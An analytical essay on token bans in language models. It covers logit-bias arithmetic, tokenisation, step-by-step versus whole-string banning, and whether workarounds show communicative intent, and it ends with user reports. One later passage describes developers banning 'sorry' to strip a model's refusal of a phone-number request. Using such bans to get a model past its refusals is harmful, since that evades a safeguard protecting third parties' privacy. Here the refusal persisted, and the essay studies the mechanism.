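# Language models routing around banned words: what it shows about communicative intent

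## How a word is banned, and what is claimed when the model finds another

If an operator stops a language model from writing "two" and then asks it how many hands people have, the model may answer "too", which is the wrong word but sounds the same as the right one.

Language models are programs that continue a text, and the people and companies who run them sometimes ban words. In AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game in which a model writes the story, players used a list of banned words to keep out clichés, subjects they disliked, such as witchcraft, and modern technology in historical settings, according to AI Dungeon's *What happened to Banned Words?*. Often the banned word disappears but its content returns in another spelling or phrase. One explanation is that something in the model held the meaning before any word was chosen, and that the meaning remained when one word was banned. A simpler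 explanation is that the ban removes the most likely continuation and the next most likely takes its place. Choosing between them requires some knowledge of how a ban works, because it acts on less than most people suppose.

### Tokens, logits and the arithmetic of a ban

A model reads and writes in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, often with the space in front of it, and each has a number as its ID. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, had a vocabulary of around 50,000. At every step the model computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

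pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. A sampling program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If the operator sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, the program picks the most likely token instead. The program adds the token to the text, the model processes the longer text, and the cycle repeats.

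A token ban works by lowering the token's logit. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* defines a logit bias as a number from -100 to 100 that the system adds to a chosen token's logit before sampling. If a token has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and a bias of b multiplies those odds by e^b. A bias of -1 leaves about 37% of the original odds. A bias of -100 multiplies them by roughly 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is enough to overcome any realistic lead the token had. OpenAI's help article on the parameter says only that -100 will block a token "in most cases".

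After a token is banned, softmax scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one again, a step known as renormalisation. In an invented example for the question about hands, the probabilities are 0.96 for " two", 0.02 for " 2", 0.01 for " four" and 0.01 for all other tokens together. Removing " two" leaves 0.04, and dividing each remaining probability by 0.04 gives 0.50 for "2", 0.25 for " four" and 0.25 for the rest. The numeral is still twice as likely as " four", but the chance of a false answer rises because the probability of " four" has gone from 0.01 to 0.25.

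Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, a post by the company behind AI Dungeon from the first months of GPT-3's public testing, reports that GPT-3, when asked for the capital of France, assigned a probability of 41% to " Paris" and 13% to " par". A bias of -1 on " Paris" lowered it to 20% and raised " par" to 18%, close to the 21% and 18% that the formula predicts. " Paris" was still the most likely token, so the model still produced it at temperature zero. With a bias of -10, the model wrote " paris" in lower case, using the tokens " par" and "is". Latitude then suppressed " par" as well, and GPT-3 answered "France is a country".

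The published probabilities explain that last result. " France" started at about 2%, barely ahead of " The" and " fr". Removing the two most probable tokens raises it to about 4%. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token remaining, so it opened with " France" despite that low probability.

### Why a word is not a token

Operators want to ban words, but the bias parameter accepts only token IDs. In OpenAI's help article, "time" has the ID 2435 and " time", with a leading space, has the ID 640, so a ban on the word needs both. Latitude found that GPT-3's vocabulary had single tokens for " suddenly", " Suddenly" and "Suddenly", but not for "suddenly" in lower case without a space, which the model had to build from smaller tokens. Punctuation can be harder to ban. A script posted by a developer under the name sam-paech has to list many IDs to ban the em dash, because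 the vocabulary contains tokens that join the dash to a word, such as "—all", "—with" and "—we".

A ban can therefore miss the word it targets and affect unrelated words. Latitude said it dropped AI Dungeon's word list because a ban on "car" might leave the capitalised "Car" untouched while discouraging "cartoon", "carry" and "scar". *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. If "catatonic" splits into "cat" and "atonic", banning it at its first token also bans "cat" and every other word that begins with that token. For words made of several tokens, Latitude lowered the chance of the first one, and it acknowledged that this might make some acceptable but rare words unavailable.

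Measuring how likely a model is to use a word runs into the same difficulty. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, handles it by adding up as many as eight surface variants of each word: the form as given, lower case, capitalised and upper case, each with and without a leading space. For a variant v with token sequence t(v), the quantity is

P₀ = Σᵥ P(t(v) | context) · P(end | context, t(v))

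The first factor is the product of the variant's token probabilities. The second is the probability that the word stops there, so "Paris" counts but "Parisian" does not. The sum covers several ways of producing the word, and a ban on a single token ID blocks only one of them. Some of what looks like ingenuity under a ban is just the model using another.

### Three kinds of prohibition

A token ban is any rule applied during generation that makes a token unavailable, usually a large negative logit bias. Software outside the model adds this bias after the model computes its logits. Unless the operator mentions the ban in the prompt, the model is not told about it. The model can read its own earlier output, including any odd word the ban produced, but nothing in the text marks that word as a result of the ban.

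A banned-phrase sampler works on strings of text instead of token IDs. It waits until a forbidden word or phrase has appeared in full, goes back to where the phrase began, and samples again. Banning "catatonic" therefore leaves "cat" available. KoboldCpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, offers such a sampler. According to its release notes, matching ignores capitalization, and the program delays its output slightly, in proportion to the length of the longest banned phrase, so that it can go back before the user sees the phrase. The model then continues from text that contains no trace of the deleted phrase.

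A prompt prohibition is an instruction in ordinary language, included in the text the model receives. OpenAI used one in 2026 because its GPT-5.5 model often used goblin metaphors in Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a training reward that favoured metaphors with creatures in them. Willison (2026), a software developer who collects such instructions, reproduces the wording, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" and makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant to the query. A list of token IDs could not express that exception. The rule bans a subject except in certain circumstances, so the model has to interpret the rule to apply it.

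A model told not to use a word may still use it. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 2,500 prompts that each had one natural one-word answer, told it not to use that word, and drew 16 answers per prompt. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples where P₀, its probability without the instruction, was below 0.2, and in 44% where P₀ was 0.8 or more. The instruction sometimes made the word more likely. It raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer still contained the word, compared with 13% of those where the model complied. AI Dungeon advises its players, from experience, to describe what the story should contain, because a model that reads "don't think about the blue banana" may have trouble leaving blue bananas out.

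The model can see a prohibition in its prompt but not a silent token ban, so a workaround shows different things in the two cases. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France without the word "Paris" and the model answers "the city on the Seine", which Rana imagines as a sensible reply. The substitution shows that the model can follow instructions. If a silent token ban produces the same phrase, the model is neither complying with an instruction nor evading a rule it knows about, because it was never told of the ban. Whatever preserved the content was already part of how the model ordinarily continues a text.

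Silent bans are thus the more informative case, and they are getting harder to impose on commercial models. OpenAI warns that support for parameters varies between models, particularly the newer reasoning models, which write out working before they answer. Its reference page gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the original GPT-4 and for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model in its help article's demonstration. Microsoft listed logit bias as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models on its Azure service in 2025. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists logit bias as "Ignored", so a ban sent to a Claude model through that interface has no effect. AI Dungeon cited the same trend when it replaced its word list with written instructions. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still alter the logits directly, so new evidence about silent bans will have to come largely from such models.

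### What comes out in place of the word

A workaround is output that conveys roughly the same content as the banned wording without using it. The term applies whether or not the model knew of the ban. Workarounds range from trivial spelling changes to whole new phrases. Not every ban produces one, and in the last three rows of the table, the output failed to convey the content.

| What happens | Banned | Output | Origin of the example |
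|---|---|---|---|
| Other casing or spacing | " Paris" | " paris" | Latitude |
| Other token split | " two" as one token | " two" built from " t" and "wo" | invented |
| Misspelling or homophone | "two" | "too" | the question about hands |
| Inflected form | "shimmered" | "shimmering" | invented |
| Synonym | "pot" | "saucepan" | OpenAI |
| Paraphrase | "Paris" | "the city on the Seine" | Rana, for a prompt prohibition |
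| False answer | " two" | " four" | invented |
| Change of subject | " Paris" and " par" | "France is a country" | Latitude |
| Garble | thousands of tokens | repetition, misspelling, incoherence | Paech and colleagues |

The boundaries are loose. Latitude's " paris" is a change of case, but the model could produce it only by splitting the word into different tokens. The invented " two" built from fragments is odder because the reader sees exactly the word the operator meant to exclude, and only the token IDs differ. Small changes of form are common. Paech and colleagues cite work on machine translation by Josef Jon and others (2023), in which models got around bans with minor respellings and closely related word forms.

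Synonyms look more impressive, but OpenAI's example is modest. In a help article, OpenAI bans one token for "pot" in a recipe generator and says the recipe "might" now mention a saucepan. It doesn't report how often that happened, or how often the recipe changed to an oven dish.

The same article contains a case that fits none of the rows well. Given "Once upon a" and a ban on both forms of "time", GPT-3.5 Turbo continued with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", the opening of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The result is fluent and avoids the banned word, but it turns a fairy tale into a poem about grief. It is hard to say whether any content persisted or was lost, because an unfinished "Once upon a" does not commit the writer to a particular content. The question about the capital of France has one right answer, so an observer can check whether the output still gives it.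 Calling something a workaround presupposes a content to compare it with, and in open-ended writing the observer often supplies that content only after seeing the substitute.

### What the workaround is supposed to prove

People who see a meaning behind the substitution may be making any of three claims, and evidence for a modest claim does not automatically support the more ambitious ones.

The modest claim is that the model represents content apart from wording. Some internal state would be much the same whether the model is about to write "two", "2" or "a pair", but would differ if the answer were going to be four. That state might have no effect on the model's choice of words, which could depend on something else.

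A stronger claim is that this representation steers the output. A content plan is a state that represents what is to be said before the words are chosen and helps cause that choice. An experimenter could test for one by banning both " two" and " four", then changing the number represented inside the model from two to four while leaving the prompt and the ban alone. If the model has a content plan, the output should change accordingly, perhaps from "too" to "for". If the homophone came only from resemblance between tokens, changing the represented number should make no difference. A content plan need not be elaborate, reach far ahead or involve any thought of a reader.

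The strongest claim is that what persists amounts to a communicative intention, a notion from the philosopher Paul Grice. On his account, a speaker who means something by an utterance intends it to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief. The speaker also intends the audience to recognise that intention, and the recognition to help produce the effect.

A communicative intention requires much more than a content plan. To answer the question about hands, a content plan has to represent a number. A communicative intention would have to involve a listener, a belief the speaker wants the listener to acquire, and the listener's recognition of what the speaker is trying to do. Philosophers dispute whether even human speakers need to meet all of Grice's conditions, and with a language model there is the further question of whose intention it would be.

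## Two explanations of a workaround and how to tell them apart

The idea that a model still has the same meaning to express after a word is banned is appealing in large part because a workaround looks purposeful. The model uses other words and seems to express the same thing. People and animals also take another route when something they want is blocked, and psychologists treated such detours as a sign of mind long before language models existed.

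### The argument from detours

In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, William James (1918) compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly straight towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of going around it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way round. Romeo's end is fixed and he can vary his path indefinitely, whereas the filings' path is fixed and only accident decides whether it leads to the magnet. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles, which stay lodged under an upturned jar of water, and a frog, which swims back down and gets out under the rim. He took the pursuit of ends and the choice of means to be the mark of a mind.

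A language model that can't use the token "Paris" might write "the city on the Seine" instead, much as Romeo finds another way to Juliet when a wall blocks his path. The wording changes but the content stays the same, so the wording seems to be a means of conveying the content.

One of James's own cases shows how disputable that inference is. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog often wipes with the left one. Two nineteenth-century writers, Pflüger and Lewes, argued that a mere mechanism would only have kept moving the stump, and inferred that the leg had moved for a purpose. James reported this argument without endorsing it. In his next chapter, he wrote that the frog's spinal cord contains arrangements of cells and fibres that convert skin irritation into defensive movements.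 He added that the stump often does move uselessly for a while before the other foot takes over.

Twentieth-century philosophers tried to define goal-directed behaviour without referring to minds. According to Salmon's *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Richard Braithwaite identified two features of such behaviour in 1953. Plasticity means that the agent has more than one way to reach the goal and tries another if the first fails. Variancy means that the agent can reach the goal from a wide range of starting conditions. His examples were rats in mazes and homing torpedoes, and he thought that talking about a torpedo's goal was only shorthand for a long causal explanation. Ernest Nagel, who preferred examples from physiology, used a similar pair of features. He called a system plastic if it can reach a state by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if it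 adjusts, within limits, to disturbances that would keep it from that state. For example, the water content of mammals' blood stays near 90% because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it at rates that depend on the current level.

A marble in a bowl seems to qualify too. It reaches the bottom from any point on the rim, and if someone nudges it, it rolls back. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that several independent variables govern the system. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau responds with pendulums that meet this requirement. One hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, so two independent variables govern it. Another has a steel bob and a magnet underneath, so gravity and magnetism both pull it back to rest. Adding a magnet doesn't give a pendulum a goal, and Bedau argues that each repair of the definition either still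 counts some pendulum as goal-directed or excludes the kidneys.

Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, thinks the marble is easier to deal with. If you put barriers on the inside of the bowl until it resembles a maze, the marble gets stuck on its way down, whereas a rat in a maze finds another passage.

This reply helps in thinking about banned words, because bans differ in how much they block. Banning one token when a good synonym is available is like putting a single pebble in a marble's path. The marble rolls past it because the slope on either side still leads down. To build something like a maze, an experimenter has to block the obvious alternatives as well. Latitude did this on a very small scale when it suppressed both " Paris" and " par", and GPT-3 then failed to name the capital. That was one prompt on a model from 2020, so it is weak evidence about current models,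 but the argument from detours depends on obstacles of this kind.

Getting around an obstacle does not show that an animal represents its goal. Portia spiders make long detours while hunting, even when this takes the prey out of sight, and they appear to survey the ground before they set off. But Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, cites experiments in which the spider followed a simple rule, choosing its direction at each moment by whether there were horizontal lines in its field of view. Okasha concludes that behaviour alone is far from enough to determine the goal. He thinks the most promising ground for calling a process goal-directed is an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause the process. For a model's choice of words, that state is a content plan.

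Goal-directedness may also come in degrees. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, propose measuring persistence as how much more likely than chance an entity is to move towards its goal after a disturbance. Correcting for chance matters because even something moving at random will sometimes head the right way. Collections of striking workarounds usually lack this baseline. Someone who counts the synonyms that follow a ban also needs to know how many would appear if the model had no plan and only chose words that suited the context.

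### People who cannot find a word

There is good evidence that people can still have a message to convey when they cannot find a word for it. *How object naming dissociates from repetition and comprehension impairments* describes anomia, or difficulty in finding words, as a hallmark of aphasia, the language impairment that can follow brain damage. The errors resemble what a language model writes when a word is banned. *Maladaptive Plasticity in Aphasia*, a brain-imaging study, lists related words, such as "running" for "walking", along with errors of sound, invented words and circumlocutions. In a circumlocution, a person who cannot produce "corkscrew" may say "the thing for opening wine".

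The usual interpretation is that such a speaker has the idea but cannot find the word. *Naming and Knowing Revisited*, a study of naming in progressive brain disease, describes the classical aphasias as a failure to access words while the concepts remain intact. After a stroke, a person may call a dog "doll" on one trial and name it correctly on another, which would be odd if they had lost the concept of a dog. This pattern supports models of speech production like the psychologist Willem Levelt's, in which a speaker prepares a message before selecting words for it.

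Clinicians do not draw this conclusion from circumlocutions alone, because these can also come from damage to a person's store of word meanings, in which case comprehension suffers too. *A Principled Relation between Reading and Naming in Acquired and Developmental Anomia* explains that damage to the conceptual system also stops people from naming things. Such damage affects their ability to recognise and use objects as well, so someone who fails to name a corkscrew but then opens a bottle with it has shown that the concept is intact.

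A chatbot can't open a bottle, so the equivalent evidence has to come from its other answers or its internal states. The comparison is also loose because in anomia the speaker's own word retrieval fails, while under a token ban the model's retrieval works normally. The model may even give the banned word the highest score, which separate software then discards. Anomia shows that one kind of speaker can have a message without being able to retrieve the word for it, but it doesn't show whether a language model has a message at all.

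### Why the runners-up mean the same thing

The plain explanation is that a silent ban is not part of the model's input, so the model cannot react to it when it first changes the output. At that step, the model computes the same logits it would have computed without the ban, and the replacement token comes from that unchanged ranking. This explanation must still account for why the next candidates so often share a meaning with the banned one.

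*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the reason while discussing how to score multiple-choice tests. One question asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and offers "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A language model assigns probability to every possible string, including "Bathtub", which is not on the list but is a more natural answer than "Whirlpool bath". The probabilities must add up to one, so different wordings of one idea compete, and whatever goes to "Bathtub" is lost to "Whirlpool bath". Given a choice between "USA" and "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 picks "USA". If the tester writes "U.S. of A." instead, GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability, because "Canada" is a much more common string.

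This competition between wordings is a nuisance for test designers, but it also makes workarounds readily available. When the software removes one wording, the model still has the other wordings that suit the same question.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, put the idea into symbols. For an answer ℓ to a prompt x, let G be the set of all strings that express the same concept, including ℓ itself. The competition that ℓ faces is the probability of the whole set minus the probability of ℓ, or P(G | x) − P(ℓ | x). Their full measure adds this up over all the listed answers. A short step leads from there to the chance of a workaround. If an operator bans ℓ and keeps everything else in its original proportions, the chance that the output still expresses the concept is

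W = (P(G | x) − P(ℓ | x)) / (1 − P(ℓ | x))

Suppose the banned wording had probability 0.6 and all wordings of the concept together had 0.9. Then W is 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 75%. If all the wordings together had only 0.65, W would fall to 12.5%. The formula uses only the distribution of probability over wordings and a decision about which strings belong in G, with no term for a plan or a purpose. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a full list of these strings is rarely available, because a vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens and many of them are partial synonyms.

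How widely a model spreads probability across different wordings depends on the prompt. In an illustration by Wiegreffe and colleagues, "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for every other string. If "whirlpool bath" were banned, "puddle" would make up at least 78% of the outputs, and synonyms like "bathtub" at most 22%. When a prompt concentrates probability on a few wordings, banning the correct one can therefore lead the model to give a wrong answer.

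Such prompts are common. When Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the answer choices in the prompt and added two worked examples, instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions) put so much probability on the listed strings that other wordings could have changed the models' choice in no more than 5% of cases on any of three datasets. A ban in that situation leaves the software to choose among strings to which the model gave very low probability, and Holtzman and colleagues warn that probabilities in that range are poorly calibrated.

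It is less clear how much surface form competition affects test scores. Holtzman and colleagues corrected for it by dividing each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". This raised the largest GPT-3 model's score from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier part of ARC, another science test. Wiegreffe and colleagues object that the correction changes other things too, so a higher score does not show that competition had lowered the original one. The dispute is not about whether rival wordings exist, but it does mean that nobody should assume every banned word has many synonyms that could replace it.

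### Banning one step at a time

The formula for W assumes that the software discards every output containing the banned wording and keeps the others in their original proportions, which is called conditioning on the whole string. A token ban instead acts at each step, removing only the tokens that would complete the banned wording at that point and renormalising the probabilities of the rest.

Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) show the difference in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* with a model that writes two letters, each A or B. The four strings AA, AB, BA and BB are equally likely, and the operator forbids AA. Conditioning removes AA and divides its probability equally among the other three strings, so each gets one third. Under a step-by-step ban, the first letter is still A half the time, because A on its own breaks no rule. The software then blocks a second A, leaving only B.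 All of AA's probability therefore goes to AB, the other string that starts with A, which rises to one half while BA and BB stay at one quarter each.

The distortion grows when the model's predictions are more confident. If A and B are still equally likely as first letters, but the probability of B after A is 0.0001, then AB has a probability of 0.00005 and the model would almost never write it. The step-by-step ban still gives AB a probability of one half.

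| String | Equal case: model alone | Conditioning | Step by step | B rare after A: model alone | Conditioning | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.49995 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49995 | 0.25 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49995 | 0.25 |

In the second case the step-by-step ban produces AB about 5,000 times as often as conditioning does. The general rule follows from the two ways of rescaling. Conditioning divides the probability of an allowed string once, by Z, the total probability of all allowed strings. The step-by-step ban divides at every step by 1 − eᵢ, where eᵢ is the probability of the tokens it blocks at step i. For any allowed string, then,

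(probability step by step) / (probability under conditioning) = Z / Πᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

where Π means that the factors for all the steps are multiplied together. In the equal case Z is 0.75 and the only factor below one is 0.5, which gives 1.5. In the other case Z is 0.50005 and the factor is 0.0001, which gives about 5,000. A step where the ban blocks nearly everything the model expected makes the denominator tiny, and several such steps multiply.

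Real words behave like the second case. Suppose a model is about to answer "photosynthesis" and its vocabulary splits the word into " photos" and "ynthesis". It begins with " photos" 90% of the time and then continues with "ynthesis" 99.9% of the time. If the operator blocks "ynthesis", 90% of outputs still begin with " photos", but they must continue with alternatives that together had a 0.1% chance. The likely results are "photosinthesis" and similar misspellings. Under conditioning, fewer than 1% of outputs would begin with " photos". The rest would begin differently, perhaps with "the process by which plants make sugar". These numbers are invented, but the plain explanation predicts such misspellings whenever a ban takes effect in the middle of a word. Garbled words did appear when Melcer and colleagues banned single letters.

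They also checked the distortion on a simulated model that writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. In one condition, they banned every string beginning with A except AAC. That leaves 19 allowed strings, so AAC should make up about 5% of the output. When the model generates step by step, AAC makes up about a third, because every string that starts with A has to become AAC. The gap they measured between the step-by-step output and the ideal distribution is consistent with this calculation.

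None of this happens if the banned word is a single token and the ban acts only at the start of an answer. Then Z equals 1 − e₁, the ratio is one, and the two methods agree. But even a single-token ban can act too late. If a model has already written "an" before the ban blocks " elephant", the next word must start with a vowel sound to be grammatical.

Operators accept the distortion because the exact method can be very slow. The simplest way to condition on the whole string is to generate complete outputs and discard any that break the rule. If each token has a 1% chance of breaking it, a 200-token text takes between seven and eight attempts on average. At 5%, it takes more than 28,000.

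A misspelling is not evidence that the model had no content plan, even though it looks a lot like iron filings pressed against a card, which kept moving in their usual direction until the card stopped them. James's frog escaped by swimming back down, but a model under a token ban cannot take back a token it has already written. Once it has written " photos" and "ynthesis" is unavailable, even a model with a good plan would have trouble finishing the word.

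### How much a synonym proves

The content-plan and probability-shift explanations can both be true. The software renormalises the model's numbers, and a content plan, if there is one, would be among the causes of those numbers. A model planning to convey that people have two hands would carry out the plan by raising the logits of " two", " 2" and " a" (as the start of "a pair"). The most likely token would then be followed by near-synonyms, and if it were banned, one of them would take its place. "Probability moved to the next most likely token" would be a correct description in that case too.

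The two explanations differ on why the model ranks the wordings as it does. One internal state may represent the answer and raise the probability of all its wordings together. Or the model may have learned a separate connection between each wording and this sort of context, because the training text contains "two" after some phrases about hands and "a pair" after others. A model could also do some of each. Wiegreffe and colleagues remark that a question should push a model towards the right concept without favouring one wording over another. That is a reasonable expectation about probabilities, but either mechanism could produce this pattern.

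A plan alone would not determine the model's next wording, either. The philosopher Carl Hempel raised the same kind of problem about explaining the parts of animals by their functions, which Salmon illustrates with a jackrabbit. The animal must get rid of heat and does so through its large ears, but dogs pant and people sweat, so the need for cooling does not imply large ears. Similarly, a model that plans to convey the number two could write "2", "a pair" or "one more than one". Predicting which of these it will write after a ban still requires the model's probabilities.

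A single synonym can be weak evidence that a content plan drives the model's choice of words. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the odds of a plan start out even, and a synonym would follow a ban 90% of the time with a plan and 70% of the time without one, since synonyms suit the context anyway. These numbers are invented, but the second has to be high if surface form competition is common. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, which raises the probability of a plan from 50% to 56%.

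A failed workaround is stronger evidence than a successful one. With the same numbers, an output that loses the content has a 10% chance if there is a plan and a 30% chance if there isn't, so one such output lowers the probability of a plan from 50% to 25%. Someone who collects only successful workarounds leaves out the more informative evidence.

Collecting more synonyms helps less than it seems to. If ten of them were independent pieces of evidence, they would together raise the probability from 50% to about 93%. But the 70% figure was a guess about how often context alone yields a synonym. A sceptic who sees ten synonyms in a row can reasonably raise that guess to 90%, which makes the likelihood ratio one, so the synonyms no longer favour either explanation. Telling the two apart requires a different kind of observation, one that is more likely under one explanation than the other.

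### Five tests

An experimenter can first check whether the output keeps the proposition or only an association. "Puddle" is associated with water but doesn't answer the question about submerging oneself. Opposites provide a stricter test because they occur in the same contexts as the words they reverse. If the banned word is "rose" in a sentence about a company's profits, "fell" fits the grammar and the topic but makes the sentence false. Such reversals should be common if substitutes are chosen by association alone and rare if they are chosen to convey a definite content. For the test to be fair, the experimenter has to fix the members of the set G before seeing the output. The experimenter also needs a baseline of the kind Lee and McShea use, such as the rate at which the same substitutes appear when the banned word would have been wrong.

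Changing the sampler while keeping the same model separates the effects of enforcement from those of the model. The same prompt can be run with a step-by-step token ban, a banned-phrase sampler, and a procedure that discards whole outputs. If "photosinthesis" appears under the first but not the other two, the misspelling came from the method of banning and is not evidence about meaning. Content that appears under all three at least belongs to the model's own distribution. That would still fit the plain explanation, so the comparison is more useful for ruling out bad evidence than for finding good evidence.

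A more interesting test is whether the model repairs its mistakes. James quotes the German writer Liebmann, who argued that a man who says "I must go to the coal to buy the wharf" notices at once that he has gone wrong, whereas a slow clock never corrects itself. The experimenter can force a wrong token into a model's answer, such as " four" in reply to the question about hands, and let the model continue. If " two" is still banned, a successful repair would itself have to be a workaround, such as "four, or rather a pair". Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, argue that goal-directed behaviour must also end in a meaningful way, by registering success, persisting, or giving up coherently. A model that conveys "a pair" and then keeps producing substitutes for the same number would do badly on this requirement.

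Repair can also be explained without assuming that an intended answer persisted from before the error. Written text is full of corrections, so a model learns what usually follows a mistake. More importantly, the question is still in the prompt, so the model can work out the answer again after the forced " four". The same is true of any workaround in which the prompt determines the content.

It therefore helps to ask for something the prompt does not supply. Suppose a model told to name a fruit nearly always says "apple". With " apple" banned, " banana" satisfies the request just as well. If the ban merely promotes the runner-up, we should expect " banana" or another fruit. "The round red one that grows in orchards" would be surprising, because people asked to name a fruit don't usually answer like that. It would suggest that the model had settled on apples before choosing a word. Say that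 such a description has a 20% chance if there is a plan and a 1% chance otherwise. Seeing it once would raise the probability of a plan from 50% to 95%, even though it is unlikely either way. Seeing " banana" would lower the probability only slightly, to about 45%, because a model with a plan might make a new one. As Okasha points out, people whose first attempt fails also sometimes try other means and sometimes change the goal.

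Finally, an experimenter can look for an internal state that represents the content before the word appears. This is the most direct test, and the others cannot replace it because behaviour that looks planned may come from a simple rule, as the Portia spider shows. The state must also help to cause the choice of words. Okasha describes the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's standard for rats that press a lever for food. The experimenter conditions the rat so that it no longer values the food, then checks whether it keeps pressing. A rat that does is acting from habit. The equivalent test for a model is to change the represented number from two to four and check whether the workaround changes to match.

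## What users and developers have seen

The question about hands comes from Samuel Shapley, who described his trials with token bans in a report on the website of Weights & Biases, which makes tools for machine-learning developers. He used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023, so his results are now historical. They are still among the most varied informal observations of a silent ban, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

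### From "two" to waffles

When "two" was banned, GPT-3.5 said that humans have four hands, while GPT-4 produced "too", "to" and "twp". GPT-4's errors look more purposeful because a reader can guess the right number from any of them, but none of them means two. "Too" and "to" sound like the banned word, and "twp" is an adjacent-key typo for it. A model that ranks tokens partly by their resemblance to "two" could produce all three without representing the number separately from the word.

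Shapley then told GPT-4 to use only real words, and it answered correctly. His report does not print the answer, though "one on each arm" would be much more interesting than "2". The literal meaning of the instruction doesn't fully explain its effect, because "too" and "to" are real words and it ruled out only "twp". It may have made well-formed answers more likely in general, but one unprinted reply is not enough evidence to tell.

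In his larger trial, a program went through 10,000 common words, banning each one and asking the model to repeat it. The model replied to "world" with the near-synonyms "planet", "globe", "earth" and "universe", and to "belgians" with "chocolate", "waffles" and "fries". Other replies were anagrams of the banned word or rhymed with it.

For many of Shapley's words, association explains the replies better than preserved meaning does. If the meaning of "belgians" had survived the ban, the replies should have been something like "people from Belgium". Waffles are connected to Belgians only because the two words appear in the same texts. An anagram shares the banned word's letters and a rhyme shares its sound, but neither has to share its meaning. Association explains all of these replies, including the ones for "world", since synonyms are associates too. Preserved meaning explains only the synonyms,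 and "universe" is only a loose synonym for "world".

The repetition task was biased against finding communicative intent, though, because it asked the model to reproduce a word and gave it no fact to convey. An anagram may even be a reasonable near miss when the target is a string of letters. The question about hands is a fairer test because it has a true answer. GPT-3.5's response didn't convey that answer, while GPT-4's response stayed close to its spelling.

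### Apologies, brackets and dashes

Developers had a more practical reason to try bans when models refused requests. *[Reproducible] gpt-3.5-turbo logit_bias -100 not functioning*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum from March 2023, begins with a user who banned "model" but still saw the word in the reply, because the ban covered only the token without a leading space. Another developer wanted to remove "I'm sorry" from GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal to give someone's phone number. After he banned " sorry" with its leading space, the reply began "I'm afraid I cannot provide you with a phone number" and went on to cite privacy.

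This is a better case for persistence than the waffles, because the model still refused without its usual word. The grounds shifted a little, since the first reply cited the model's lack of access to such information and then privacy, while the second cited only privacy. The plain explanation also accounts for this case easily. The ban took effect only after the model had written "I'm", and few words other than " afraid" and " unable" commonly follow "I'm" at the start of a reply to such a request. Both lead to a refusal. The request also stayed in the prompt, where it could trigger a refusal at every later step.

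Forum users tended to describe such results as cunning. In *Gpt-3.5-turbo Does Not register logit_bias*, someone bans "time" and asks the model to finish "Once upon a". The first word of a chat reply normally has no space before it, so the ban blocked the token that would have opened the reply. The model instead repeated the "a", which was another likely way to begin, and then wrote " time", the obvious next word. With a space before it, "time" is a different token, which nobody had banned. This explains the reply without the model having discovered anything, but one participant concluded that the AI had "figured out" how to start the response it wanted, and remarked that it would still find a way to apologise without its canned words.

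Users who banned quotation marks or square brackets also saw them return, because the vocabulary has other tokens that join these marks to letters, spaces or line breaks. This does not explain one complaint, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo was prompted to use brackets and produced a particular bracket token about 40% of the time, even though that token had a bias of -100. A bias of that size should make the token practically impossible, so the more likely cause is a fault in how the service applied the ban.

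The longest such list is for dashes. In *squash the em-dash*, the developer sam-paech needed 54 token IDs to cover the longer dashes in chatgpt-4o-latest, a version of GPT-4o. Twenty-four of these tokens join a dash to the word that follows it, as in "—which" and "—including". Others contain several dashes in a row, or a dash followed by a line break. The list leaves out hyphens, so a model could still set off a clause with a hyphen between two spaces. The script, last updated in October 2025, includes no sample output, so it is evidence about vocabularies but not about what GPT-4o wrote in place of dashes.

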